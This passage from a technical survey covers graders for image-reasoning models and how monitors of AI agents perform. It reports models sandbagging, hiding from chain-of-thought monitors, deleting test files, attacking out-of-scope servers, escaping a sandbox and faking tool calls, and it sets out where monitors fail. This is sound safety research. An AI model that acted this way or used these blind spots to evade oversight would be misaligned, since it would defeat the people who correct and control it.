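In *What, Whether and How?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues, a different team from MIRA's, tested whether models can grade such steps. They collected 7,558 solutions from four small models that crop and zoom, including DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, and sorted the mistakes into seven types. Three are mistakes in seeing: missing an object, getting its color or another attribute wrong, and misjudging how objects relate. The other four are misunderstanding the question, using a tool badly, giving a final answer that doesn't match the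 reasoning, and continuing after the answer is settled. The last two aren't visible in a single step, so a grader has to compare steps.

People then labelled the 12,714 steps of 1,206 solutions to form a benchmark, ThinkWithImages-PRMBench. They marked 52.8% of the steps as correct, 41.2% as incorrect and the rest as neutral. The table shows how well people and some of the twelve models did as graders. The F1 score penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. The last two columns give the share of each type of error that the grader found.

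| Grader | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Tool errors (%) | Answers that don't match the reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 41.3 | 4.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8 | 43.6 | 38.2 | 51.7 |
| Ovis2-34B | 41.7 | 45.7 | 57.5 | 68.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 48.7 | 43.0 | 47.2 | 70.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| People | 81.2 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 85.8 |

LLaVA-OneVision-7B has the highest accuracy of the models but found fewer than 4% of the errors of any type. A grader that approved every step would be about 53% accurate, so this model seems to have done almost exactly that. The other models found more errors but made more wrong judgments overall. (The paper's text gives human accuracy as 83.6%, slightly higher than in the table.) None of these models is among the strongest of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

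Zhou and colleagues also report that most graders tend to approve samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 78.9% of correct samples but only 38.8% of incorrect ones. The size of this bias is uncertain because the paper's figures seem inconsistent. LLaVA-OneVision-72B recognized 56.5% of incorrect samples in the same comparison but found less than 22% of the errors of any type in the main results, though the two sets of figures may measure different things. Most graders also did better on written steps than on steps where the model extracts part of an image.

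Even unreliable grades can help somewhat. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had a model write eight versions of each step and kept the one that a grader scored highest. This improved accuracy by 1% to 8% for most of the models they tried, though it barely helped Pixel Reasoner. To pick the best of eight, a grader only has to rank them roughly, which is easier than deciding whether each is correct. The experiment doesn't show that this method works better than other ways of using eight attempts.

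### Rewarding useful crops

If a grader's scores become part of the reward, the model can learn to make better crops in the first place. The reward that Liu and colleagues designed asks whether the crops are sufficient to answer the question and whether they are as small as possible:

*R* = *r*ₐ꜀꜀ + *r*_format + α · *r*ₛ · *r*ₘ

The first two terms reward a correct answer and the right format. *r*ₛ is 1 if another model answers the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. For *r*ₘ, the software divides the average number of image tokens in the crops across several attempts at the same question by the number in this attempt. The weight α is between 0 and 1.

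Suppose the average is 1,000 image tokens. An attempt whose crops use 500 gets *r*ₘ = 2, and one that uses 2,000 gets 0.5. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a tiny crop that misses the object earns nothing extra. Without *r*ₘ, the model passed the sufficiency test by returning very large crops, sometimes the entire photo, and training became unstable.

The full reward also made the crops sufficient more often on HR-Bench, though far from always:

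| Crops sufficient to answer (%) | DeepEyes | Pixel Reasoner | Liu and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR-Bench 4K | 44.1 | 41.6 | 51.4 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 25.8 | 34.0 | 44.7 |

The gains were largest for questions about a single object. On V\*, the crops were sufficient for 89.6% of questions about an object's attributes but only 55.3% of those about how objects relate. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent link between crop quality and answer accuracy. They still consider good crops worth having because people can inspect the evidence, which matters in high-stakes uses.

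Hou and colleagues started from a similar finding. They had GPT-4o check whether any of a model's crops contained an object that the question asked about. When the models answered V\* questions correctly, this was true for only 57% of DeepEyes's answers, 43% of Pixel Reasoner's and under 10% of Thyme's. Thyme's figure was low mostly because it rarely cropped at all. Sometimes it wrote about a "cropped image" without having made one.

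Their own model, CodeV, edits pictures by writing Python. Its reward combines a score for the final answer with the average score of its tool steps:

*R* = λₐ꜀꜀ · *r*ₐ꜀꜀ + λ_tool · *r*_tool

A judge model scores a tool step by whether the code's output is useful evidence for answering the question. It receives the question and the output, but not the code or the chain of thought. Hou and colleagues tried judging these last two directly in early experiments, but found this brittle and resource-intensive. A crop also gives the model being judged less scope to influence the score, since that model can choose the crop's edges but can't add a written argument.

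The answer always counts for more than the tool steps, so the model can't do well by making good crops and answering badly. On questions that don't require searching the picture, the tool score stays near zero, because the model might otherwise crop just to earn points. The model loses points for obvious misuse, such as invalid coordinates or repeated crops that change nothing.

CodeV made relevant crops about 1.3 to 2 times as often as the other models that used tools, and scored 84.8% on V\*, compared with 75.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from. Hou and colleagues also trained versions with different rewards and averaged their scores across two groups of benchmarks:

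| Reward | Reasoning (%) | Perception (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 51.2 | 67.5 |
| Also consistency | 50.4 | 67.6 |
| Tool steps, judged by GPT-5-nano | 52.4 | 68.7 |
| Tool steps, judged by Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.2 | 69.7 |

Rewarding only the answer eventually led the model to stop using pictures and reason in text instead. Rewarding the tool steps as well prevented this and improved accuracy modestly. But Hou and colleagues count tool use as "faithful" if the crop contains the evidence, whether or not the model used it.

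### When the judge is another model

In the CodeV comparison, switching the judge from GPT-5-nano to Qwen made about as much difference as adding a judge in the first place. The version trained with GPT-5-nano as judge beat the answer-only version by 1.2 points on both groups of benchmarks, and the Qwen version scored a further 1.8 and 1.0 points higher. The reward therefore depends on the judge model's abilities, and the model in training may learn whatever that judge rewards.

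Both teams measured their results with GPT-4o, which found only 4.6% of tool errors in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark. Those errors include failures to locate an object with the available tools, which is close to what the two teams used GPT-4o to detect. But the teams asked it a narrower question, and deciding whether a crop shows a glove is presumably easier than finding the bad steps in a long solution. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge each case several times and compared its judgments with those of human annotators.

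Two measurements of DeepEyes on V\* suggest that the wording of the question matters. Liu and colleagues' standard should be harder to meet, because a crop may contain a relevant object without containing enough to answer the question. Yet DeepEyes met it slightly more often (59.4%) than Hou and colleagues' standard (57%). The two figures don't cover exactly the same cases, and GPT-4o may have guessed some answers from partial crops, so it would be unwise to treat either figure as precise.

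A judge that tends to approve steps can also make training less effective. Suppose 20 of every 100 steps are wrong, and the judge has the same approval rates as Gemini 2.5 Flash in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. It would approve about 63 of the 80 correct steps and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. About 16% of the approved steps would be wrong, only slightly below the 20% before judging.

In both projects, the judge used in training came from the same family as the model it judged. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, and Hou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-32B as theirs. Models from one family may misread the same pictures. Liu and colleagues' reward partly protects against this because the judge's answer has to match the known correct answer, although a lucky guess also counts. Hou and colleagues' judge has no known answer to match when it scores a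 tool step, so if it mistakes a bag for the glove, it will reward a crop of the bag.

Software could score crops without a judge if people had already marked where the objects are. Hou and colleagues decided against this for training because it requires a lot of annotation and doesn't extend to tasks without marked objects. Auditing the judge would require far less annotation, since a few hundred marked pictures would be enough to estimate how often it approves a crop that misses the object.

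## Can monitors detect misbehaviour from actions and tool results?

Checking every step of a run is too much work for many overseers. A monitor, usually another language model, has the narrower task of judging whether the whole run contains misbehaviour, such as a rigged test or a leaked file. When a model works through programs and tools, much of the evidence is in the log of its actions rather than in its chain of thought. If reasoning moves into code, overseers will depend more on what a monitor can detect from that log.

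### Three monitors

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three kinds of monitor that all receive the user's input but differ in what else they receive.

| Monitor | Chain of thought | Tool calls and their outputs | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought-only | yes | no | no |
| Action-only | no | yes | yes |
| Full-context | yes | yes | yes |

When Claude Mythos Preview deleted a file of tests, an action-only monitor would have seen the deletion, but a chain-of-thought-only monitor could have caught it only if Claude had written about it in its reasoning.

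By these definitions, a Python program that a model runs while reasoning counts as an action. The gpt-oss format normally puts such programs in the same channel as the model's private prose reasoning, so anyone building a monitor for those models has to decide whether to treat the programs as actions or as reasoning.

### Multiplying two rates

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 environments, which Guan and colleagues set out in full in their paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. There are three kinds:

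- Intervention: the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process: the problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property: the researchers can measure some property of the output, such as whether the code cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to detect it.

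*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that the score is the true-positive rate (also called recall) times the true-negative rate. Suppose a monitor reads 100 runs with misbehavior and 100 without. If it flags 80 of the first group and clears 90 of the second, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run, or none, scores zero, and one that flags runs at random with probability *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25.

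A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms, because misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 10 runs in 10,000 are bad, it will catch 8 of them and also flag 999 runs without misbehaviour.

OpenAI tested its own models and three others that show their full reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking. In almost every setting, monitoring the chain of thought worked substantially better than monitoring only actions and final outputs. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. With o4-mini, letting the monitor reason for longer helped more when it could read the chain of thought. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports much lower scores for action-only monitoring than for chain-of-thought monitoring, in two small open models.

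The choice of questions probably explains part of this gap. Two of the three kinds of evaluation are about how or why the model reached its answer, which favors a monitor that can read the model's reasoning. Suppose a prompt hints that the answer is B and the model answers B. Unless the final answer mentions the hint, an action-only monitor can only guess whether the model used it. Similarly, a numerical answer doesn't reveal which theorem the model applied. The outcome-property tests are a fairer comparison, since a monitor could in principle find the cheating in the code itself.

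### Astra against Sol

Nine months later, OpenAI ran the same suite on GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. At most lengths of reasoning, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from its chain of thought alone and from the full context, but easier to monitor from its actions alone. Monitors that could read the chain of thought still did substantially better than the action-only monitor.

Chain-of-thought monitoring got worse mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, and sometimes none. In three environments, the gap between the two models largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. The gap remained in two others, one on destructive actions and one on health questions where the intervention involves a patient's opinion. In both, the intervention changed Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained a reason that seemed independent of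 the intervention.

The action-only gains were largest in five environments, but OpenAI regards the gains in only two of them as clear improvements. In those two, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the intervention. A third environment, ShadeArena, gives the model a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one. Astra scored better there because it was worse than Sol at concealing its violation, not because it tried less hard.

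OpenAI attributes the gains in the last two environments to the monitor's mistakes about Sol. In one environment, these were two missed violations. OpenAI says Sol's chains of thought confused the monitor, which is a strange explanation for an action-only result because an action-only monitor shouldn't receive any chains of thought.

### When the model has instructions to hide

OpenAI also told Astra to misbehave, and in some tests to avoid detection. The table shows recall, the share of misbehavior that each monitor caught. (Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test.)

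| Test of Astra | Chain-of-thought-only | With actions as well |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a planted, off-limits server | 100% | 100% |
| The same attack, after Astra learns that a monitor reads its reasoning | substantially lower | 100% |
| Sandbagging on questions about dangerous knowledge, with instructions to avoid detection | under 11% | close to 0% |
| Sandbagging on programming tasks, with instructions to avoid detection | 0% | 2.1% |

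In the third row, the chain-of-thought-only monitor's recall for Sol was nearly 100%. The two columns aren't strictly comparable in the sandbagging rows, because the first monitor checked specifically for sandbagging and the second was the first layer of OpenAI's general monitoring system. The general monitor had more evidence, but it wasn't checking specifically for sandbagging and caught almost none of it on knowledge questions, even when Astra had no instructions to hide it.

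OpenAI used all three kinds of monitor in a sabotage test, but its sandbagging tests on knowledge questions and programming had no action-only monitor. In the sabotage test, the model had to complete a real coding task and also do something harmful, such as disabling monitoring. Monitors that could read the actions did significantly better than the chain-of-thought-only monitor. A full-context monitor missed almost nothing when tuned to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. OpenAI's production system did less well, because Astra sometimes kept an incident's priority too low for the security team to be paged.

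Astra also has more control over its own reasoning text than Sol. When OpenAI gave the models instructions about the form or content of their chains of thought, Astra followed them in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, and Sol in 16.1%.

In another test, Astra had to secretly solve a hard mathematics problem while doing a programming task. It could solve the problems, but a full-context monitor detected this every time. OpenAI concludes that evasion may be largely limited to misbehavior that needs no chain of thought. This may be too optimistic, because a harmful task can involve plenty of reasoning that looks innocent by itself, such as working out how the parts of a computer system connect. The monitor in the test was also set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, and a monitor in ordinary use rarely has such a specific clue.

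### What a log shows and what it leaves out

An action log can show that a model deleted a file, contacted an outside server or edited a test. A monitor doesn't have to trust the model's account of these events, and software can confirm many of them. According to OpenAI, many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for an action-only monitor to flag.

Intent is much harder to infer from a log. In the sandbagging test on dangerous knowledge, both Astra and Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to. On 400 questions, that is about 64 extra wrong answers. Each looks like an ordinary mistake, and a weaker model could give the same answers while trying its best. An overseer might notice the drop, but only by comparing the score with one from an earlier run.

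In tests summarized in the system card, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra's actions are enough to show that the attacks happened, but its chain of thought also shows that it often considered what was in scope and sometimes went ahead anyway.

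But the chain of thought shows that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence about its behavior in the real world.

Outside overseers may have to rely mostly on a model's actions. During long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries the institute should have received through OpenAI's public interface were missing.

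### Reasoning that makes a monitor worse

Adding the chain of thought doesn't always help. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a later test by the same institute, in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored simulated runs by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the runs with violations when it received only the record of actions, and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought.

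This result is the opposite of what Guan and colleagues' evaluations would suggest, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it because, as Exame notes, OpenAI disclosed neither the number of runs nor a reason for the drop. The monitor may have failed to flag some actions because they came with a plausible written justification. The institute also warns that models from one family may share blind spots. It couldn't check this with another company's model because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models.

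If a justification can mislead a monitor, an overseer could run a second monitor that is given only the actions, and investigate whenever either one raises an alarm. Together they would catch at least as much misbehaviour as the better monitor alone, but would also raise more false alarms.

OpenAI's system combines several kinds of evidence in stages. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the design that OpenAI published in October 2026. Simple classifiers first scan the model's activations. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use in the cases they flag and in a random 5% of the rest. If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code to examine the evidence. Training runs for the most advanced models go straight to the reviewer.

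OpenAI tested the system by replaying recorded activity from July 2026, when its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. A replay can't show how the system would handle an attack its designers hadn't studied. But in a live case that September, it took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet.

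### What a trace has to contain

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out when reading a trace can help at all. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the chain of thought, *O* the output and *Y* the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The trace can improve on a guess from the prompt alone only if

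*I*(*Z*; *O* | *X*) > 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the trace narrows down the output for someone who already has the prompt. If a model writes the same few sentences regardless of which program it goes on to write and whether it cheats, the value is zero and the trace is useless to a monitor.

A positive value isn't enough, because the trace may be informative about the wrong thing. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of four programs. Two are honest and two cheat, and each pair has one program that uses a loop and one that uses recursion. A trace that reveals only the choice between loop and recursion carries one bit about the output and nothing about cheating. Anwar and colleagues separate the two parts:

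*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*)

The equation is 1 = 0 + 1 for this trace and 1 = 1 + 0 for a trace that reveals only whether the program cheats.

Only the first term on the right helps the monitor, and it limits the gain in accuracy over the prompt alone to √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)), with information measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the trace contains 0.02 nats of information about cheating, even a perfect monitor gains no more than 20 percentage points. Real monitors do worse because they misread what the trace implies about the output or misjudge whether that output is bad.

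The proof assumes that *Y* depends only on the prompt and the output. If so, the trace adds no information for a perfect monitor that already has the output, although a real monitor might find the trace easier to interpret. Sandbagging doesn't fit this assumption because a deliberate wrong answer can be identical to an honest mistake. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply when the monitor is looking for a property of the model or its computation.

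They also found that a chain of thought can lose information while remaining perfectly readable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with a reward that it could also earn by cheating. The finished model's chains of thought scored 4.0 out of 4 for legibility but only 0.8 for coverage (completeness). In another version, the reward also penalized chains of thought that a monitor found suspicious but favored those that were informative about the output. This raised coverage to 2.6 and left legibility almost unchanged. A follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), reports that training for informative chains of thought also helped three models whose chains of thought had already become harder to monitor.

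### When the trace is code or a picture

Anwar and colleagues treat *Z* as written text. If a model also works in code and images, the trace has three parts: the text *T*, the code with its tool outputs *C*, and the intermediate images *V*. The standard chain rule for information then divides the total among them:

*I*(*O*; *T*, *C*, *V* | *X*) = *I*(*O*; *T* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *C* | *X*, *T*) + *I*(*O*; *V* | *X*, *T*, *C*)

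A monitor that reads only the chain of thought can access just the first term. In the invoice example, the model might write only that it will count the late invoices, while the number 37 comes from the tool output. Most of the information about the answer is then in the second term, which this monitor can't access, although the whole trace is as informative as before.

Code may also belong to the output. If an overseer wants to know whether a script contacted an outside server, the script is both a reasoning step and the behavior in question, and an action-only monitor can read it. Moving work from prose into logged code can therefore make some misbehavior easier to detect, whereas moving it into hidden activations removes it from all three terms.

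Images contribute through the third term, but only if the monitor receives and can interpret them. Their contribution will be small if the text already describes what they show. Even a large contribution wouldn't prove that the model used the images, because mutual information measures association, not causation. Anwar and colleagues make the same point about text, noting that an explanation a model makes up after choosing its answer can also satisfy their condition.

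### Problems with the evaluations

Guan and colleagues' evaluations are now widely used as benchmarks, so weaknesses in them affect most of the comparisons above. In August 2026, outside researchers who had worked with the released versions published a detailed critique of them.

The intervention tests have some of these problems. Suppose a hint raises the chance that a model answers B from 20% to 50%. The hint then accounts for at least 60% of the B answers (30 of every 50), but nobody can tell which ones. The scoring therefore gives a monitor full credit for recall if it flags at least 60% of them, whichever runs it picks. When a hint has only a weak effect, the required share is small and full credit is far too easy to get, so the method discards those questions. This can leave very few. In tests of three open models, only about 3% to 5% of 500 competition mathematics problems qualified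 on average, and different problems qualified for different models. Two models' scores on the same test may therefore be based on different questions.

The outcome-property tests are closer to real misbehavior, but it can be hard to say what counts as misbehavior. In one test, the model must write a program within a length limit that should be impossible to meet without cheating. The limit is the length of a known solution divided by some factor, so a shorter honest solution may exist. On one task with a limit of 96 characters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found an honest solution with 93. The test would still label this as cheating and penalize any monitor that correctly cleared it. In other cases the limit was so absurd that the model treated it as a typo and changed it, and it's doubtful whether that counts as cheating.

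OpenAI acknowledges that the scenarios may be unrealistic, that models may increasingly recognize them as tests, and that monitors have less misbehavior to find when models behave better. The Astra system card gives examples where monitors and graders disagreed about whether an action needed the user's permission. Some of the differences between Astra and Sol come from such disagreements.

The evaluations OpenAI describes cover mathematics, science and health questions, programming, and agents that use tools, and the monitor works from text, code and tool results. None of these evaluations tests whether a monitor can follow reasoning through intermediate images. The graders in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark had trouble judging individual image steps, so there is no reason to assume that scores from text would carry over to images.

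The intervention method could be adapted to pictures. Researchers could add a misleading label that is too small to read without zooming in to a photo, and check how often the label changes the model's answer. They could then compare a monitor that receives the zoomed-in crops with one that receives only the text.

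## Will competition move reasoning into code and images or into hidden states?

Overseers can learn from code and tool results only while models keep putting their work there. Developers choose a reasoning medium mainly for its effect on ability, speed and cost, and those pressures could push either way. The hopeful forecast is that they will push reasoning into media that people can inspect. It rests on a short argument:

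1. Hard tasks need more dependent steps than a model can take in one pass through its layers.
2. Software does exact work more cheaply and reliably than a network.
3. Agents have to act through tools anyway.
4. As models take on harder tasks, the added computation will therefore leave an external record.

The premises are all at least partly true, but they support a weaker conclusion than this one.

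### How much a model can do without writing

A long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through written tokens. Researchers measure how long is long enough with a "no-CoT time horizon" (CoT is short for chain of thought), which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model gets right half the time when it has to answer immediately.

The UK AI Security Institute estimated this horizon at about 30 minutes for GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics. OpenAI's system card includes the institute's warning that the figure may be too high because Astra's training data may have contained some of the problems. The institute also had little time for testing.

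Earlier estimates for other models were far lower. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of nine months. At that pace, going from 3.5 minutes to 30 would take more than two years, but Astra came out less than a year after Opus 4.5. Redwood's figures are also rough, because it used a model to estimate how long each problem takes a person.

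*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 37 benchmarks in all. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which makes a horizon hard to calculate, because the tests contain too few long tasks that it fails. The answer depends heavily on how the researchers deal with this:

| Method | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Fit a curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks | 2.5 hours |
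| Add ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assume Astra scores zero on them | 19 minutes |
| Leave out the benchmarks that Astra found too easy | 9 minutes |
| Take the median of the 16 benchmarks that give a usable horizon on their own | 2 to 3 minutes |

The researchers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. This agrees with the institute's estimate, but it relies on the imaginary benchmarks. The two lowest figures are probably too low because they leave out tasks that Astra does best. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes by the first method. The researchers had earlier forecast that horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

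The raw scores depend on fewer assumptions. When answering immediately, Astra solved 92% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-5.5 solved 28%. On a test that requires up to ten lookups in a row, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Astra had a different prompt that helped it answer without reasoning, which may explain part of the gap. Subramani also found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering questions that require combining several facts, without writing out the steps, although Astra still did badly on some of them.

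Models can complete only much shorter tasks silently when the work has to be reliable. With the method that gave 19 minutes, Astra's horizon for 80% success was only 1.5 minutes. Even at 80% per step, a ten-step plan would succeed about one time in ten if the errors were independent.

A model can also get more computation out of meaningless text. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, Opus 4.5 had to answer competition problems without writing out any reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when a row of numbers came before the answer. For Astra, 500 counting tokens added about 12 points on a similar test. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) explains that the extra token positions give the network more room for parallel computation, whatever text they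 hold. An overseer who logged every token would still have no record of the reasoning.

### Exact work and unavoidable actions

The case for software is stronger. When Astra had to answer at once, it solved 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles (similar to sudoku, but with arithmetic). A short search program can solve ordinary puzzles of both kinds. Developers therefore gain most from a code interpreter on tasks where silent reasoning fails. This fits the earlier finding that the benefit of code comes mainly from running it.

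But Astra also answered all 500 questions in an arithmetic test without writing any steps. A tool call uses tokens and takes time, so a model that can do small calculations without writing them out gains less from using a tool for them. The pressure to reason in images is even weaker, because the models in the tests described earlier gained little from their own drawings.

Agents also have to act through tools. A model can't delete a file or send an email inside its activations. Software can log both actions, but the log won't necessarily include the reasoning behind them.

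The record may also need protection from the agent. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, wrote that the agents were very interested in tampering with their transcripts and faked some tool calls. He argues that agents capable of long hidden reasoning could have built an elaborate false account this way without revealing it in their chains of thought. Having separate software keep logs where the agents can't access them would make this harder.

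So harder tasks should leave a record of large calculations and of actions in the world, but not necessarily of how the model decided what to calculate or do.

### The pull towards hidden states

Activations can carry far more information than the 17 or so bits in a token. Written reasoning is also slow and expensive, since each token takes a forward pass and the passes must run one after another. A company that moved some of this reasoning into activations without losing accuracy could charge less and answer sooner.

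Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, describes another motive for moving reasoning into hidden states, which is to keep competitors from copying it through distillation. In distillation, they train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, including any reasoning written as text. This motive may add little for companies like OpenAI, which already show users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought.

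Competition could then spread the design. According to Kahn, several safety experts were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told OpenAI that even if the company went no further, "others might".

### Recurrent depth, step by step

The design in dispute is recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer sends each token's vector through its stack of layers once. A looped one uses some or all of the layers repeatedly:

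1. The vectors go through a block of layers.
2. The block's output goes back in at the bottom of the same block, with the same weights, until it has made *T* passes.
3. After the last pass, the model picks a token in the usual way, and the process starts again.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* defines the effective depth as

*L*_eff = *L*_fixed + *T* × *L*_loop

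where *L*_fixed is the number of layers that run once and *L*_loop the number that repeat. Ouro-2.6B, an open model from ByteDance, runs all 48 of its layers four times, so its effective depth is 192. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, describes a variant in which a learned component decides how many passes each token gets, so that easy tokens finish early.

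A looped model that works as described above still writes a token after every set of passes and can still produce a long chain of thought, so Kahn is wrong to say that the final answer is its only output in natural language. Looping increases the amount of unwritten computation between one token and the next. The latent reasoning described at the start of this reference goes further, because its steps leave no text at all. A looped model would come close to the same result if it made enough passes per token to finish most problems before writing anything.

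### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

The Information, a technology news site, reported in early September 2026 that Astra uses recurrent depth. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of recurrent depth to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on X that the depth of computation in its frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI hasn't published the number of layers or passes, and Raschka treats the architectural details as rumor.

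If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra's silent stretch between tokens is at most twice as long as GPT-4's. This reassured some of those who had reacted most strongly. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the news very bad if true, but later said the increase was apparently minor. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that he wasn't too worried about a doubling, but that a slide towards many loops seemed "super bad".

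Astra's chain of thought is nonetheless harder to monitor than Sol's. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI links the change to Astra's greater ability to do tasks without putting the steps into words, and is confident that the architecture isn't the reason. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, added that Astra's control over its own chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models.

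This explanation doesn't rule out recurrent depth. Extra passes are supposed to help a model do more before it writes, so looping could reduce monitorability by increasing the same ability to reason silently that OpenAI blames. Some critics also think the drop is too large for general capability gains to explain. However, at most a doubling of depth seems small compared with a roughly tenfold rise in the no-CoT horizon, if that rise is real. The direct test would be to train looped and unlooped versions of a model and compare their monitorability at equal ability, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

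Critics also point out that the limit is OpenAI's own choice. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, warned that the company could massively increase the recurrence later. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, since they know the current depth only from OpenAI's statements.

### Tests on looped models

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, from October 2026, comes closest to a controlled comparison, though only with small models. Ouro lets a user change the number of passes without retraining, so the researchers ran the same models with four, six and eight passes. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess. In some tests, the researchers also told the model to use the guess but hide that it had done so. A monitor read the chain of thought and judged whether the guess had influenced the answer.

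On three tasks, more passes made the influence harder to detect. These are the monitorability scores for Ouro-1.4B when the prompt told it to conceal the guess:

| Task | Four passes (%) | Eight passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 |

In one logic puzzle, the model had to match five students to five chapter titles. With four passes, its reasoning referred to the user's guess 22 times and included a question about how to reach the answer without relying on that guess. With six passes, it referred to the guess 6 times, mostly as a check on the model's own work. With eight passes, it didn't mention the guess, and the model gave the same final answer.

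The chains of thought didn't get shorter overall, and changes in monitorability didn't correlate significantly with changes in length or accuracy. But the other five tasks showed no steady decline. Ouro's default is also four passes, so eight may push the model outside its normal range.

The researchers also compared Nanbeige with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal the guess or other deciding factor, Nanbeige averaged 78.8%, and the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Looping by itself therefore doesn't seem to make a model unusually hard to monitor, although these models also differ in training data and much else.

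Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A second pass through the same layers takes about as much computation as the first, so the saving has to come from using a smaller model or writing fewer tokens. Going from four passes to eight nearly doubled Ouro-2.6B's computation, but under the concealment prompt its average response stayed at about 3,500 tokens and its success rate rose only from 76.1% to 77.0%. A model trained to use eight passes might do better, but the result shows that competition won't necessarily push developers to keep adding loops.

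### Necessary reasoning that leaves things out

The hopeful forecast also assumes that when a model has to write its reasoning down, the text will reveal what matters. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with models of up to 31 billion parameters. They distinguish four levels of necessity:

- Level 0: the model may not need the chain of thought at all.
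- Level 1: it needs the chain of thought to reach the answer.
- Level 2: it also needs the chain of thought to process the particular factor that the monitor is looking for.
- Level 3: it has to spend several consecutive forward passes mainly on that factor.

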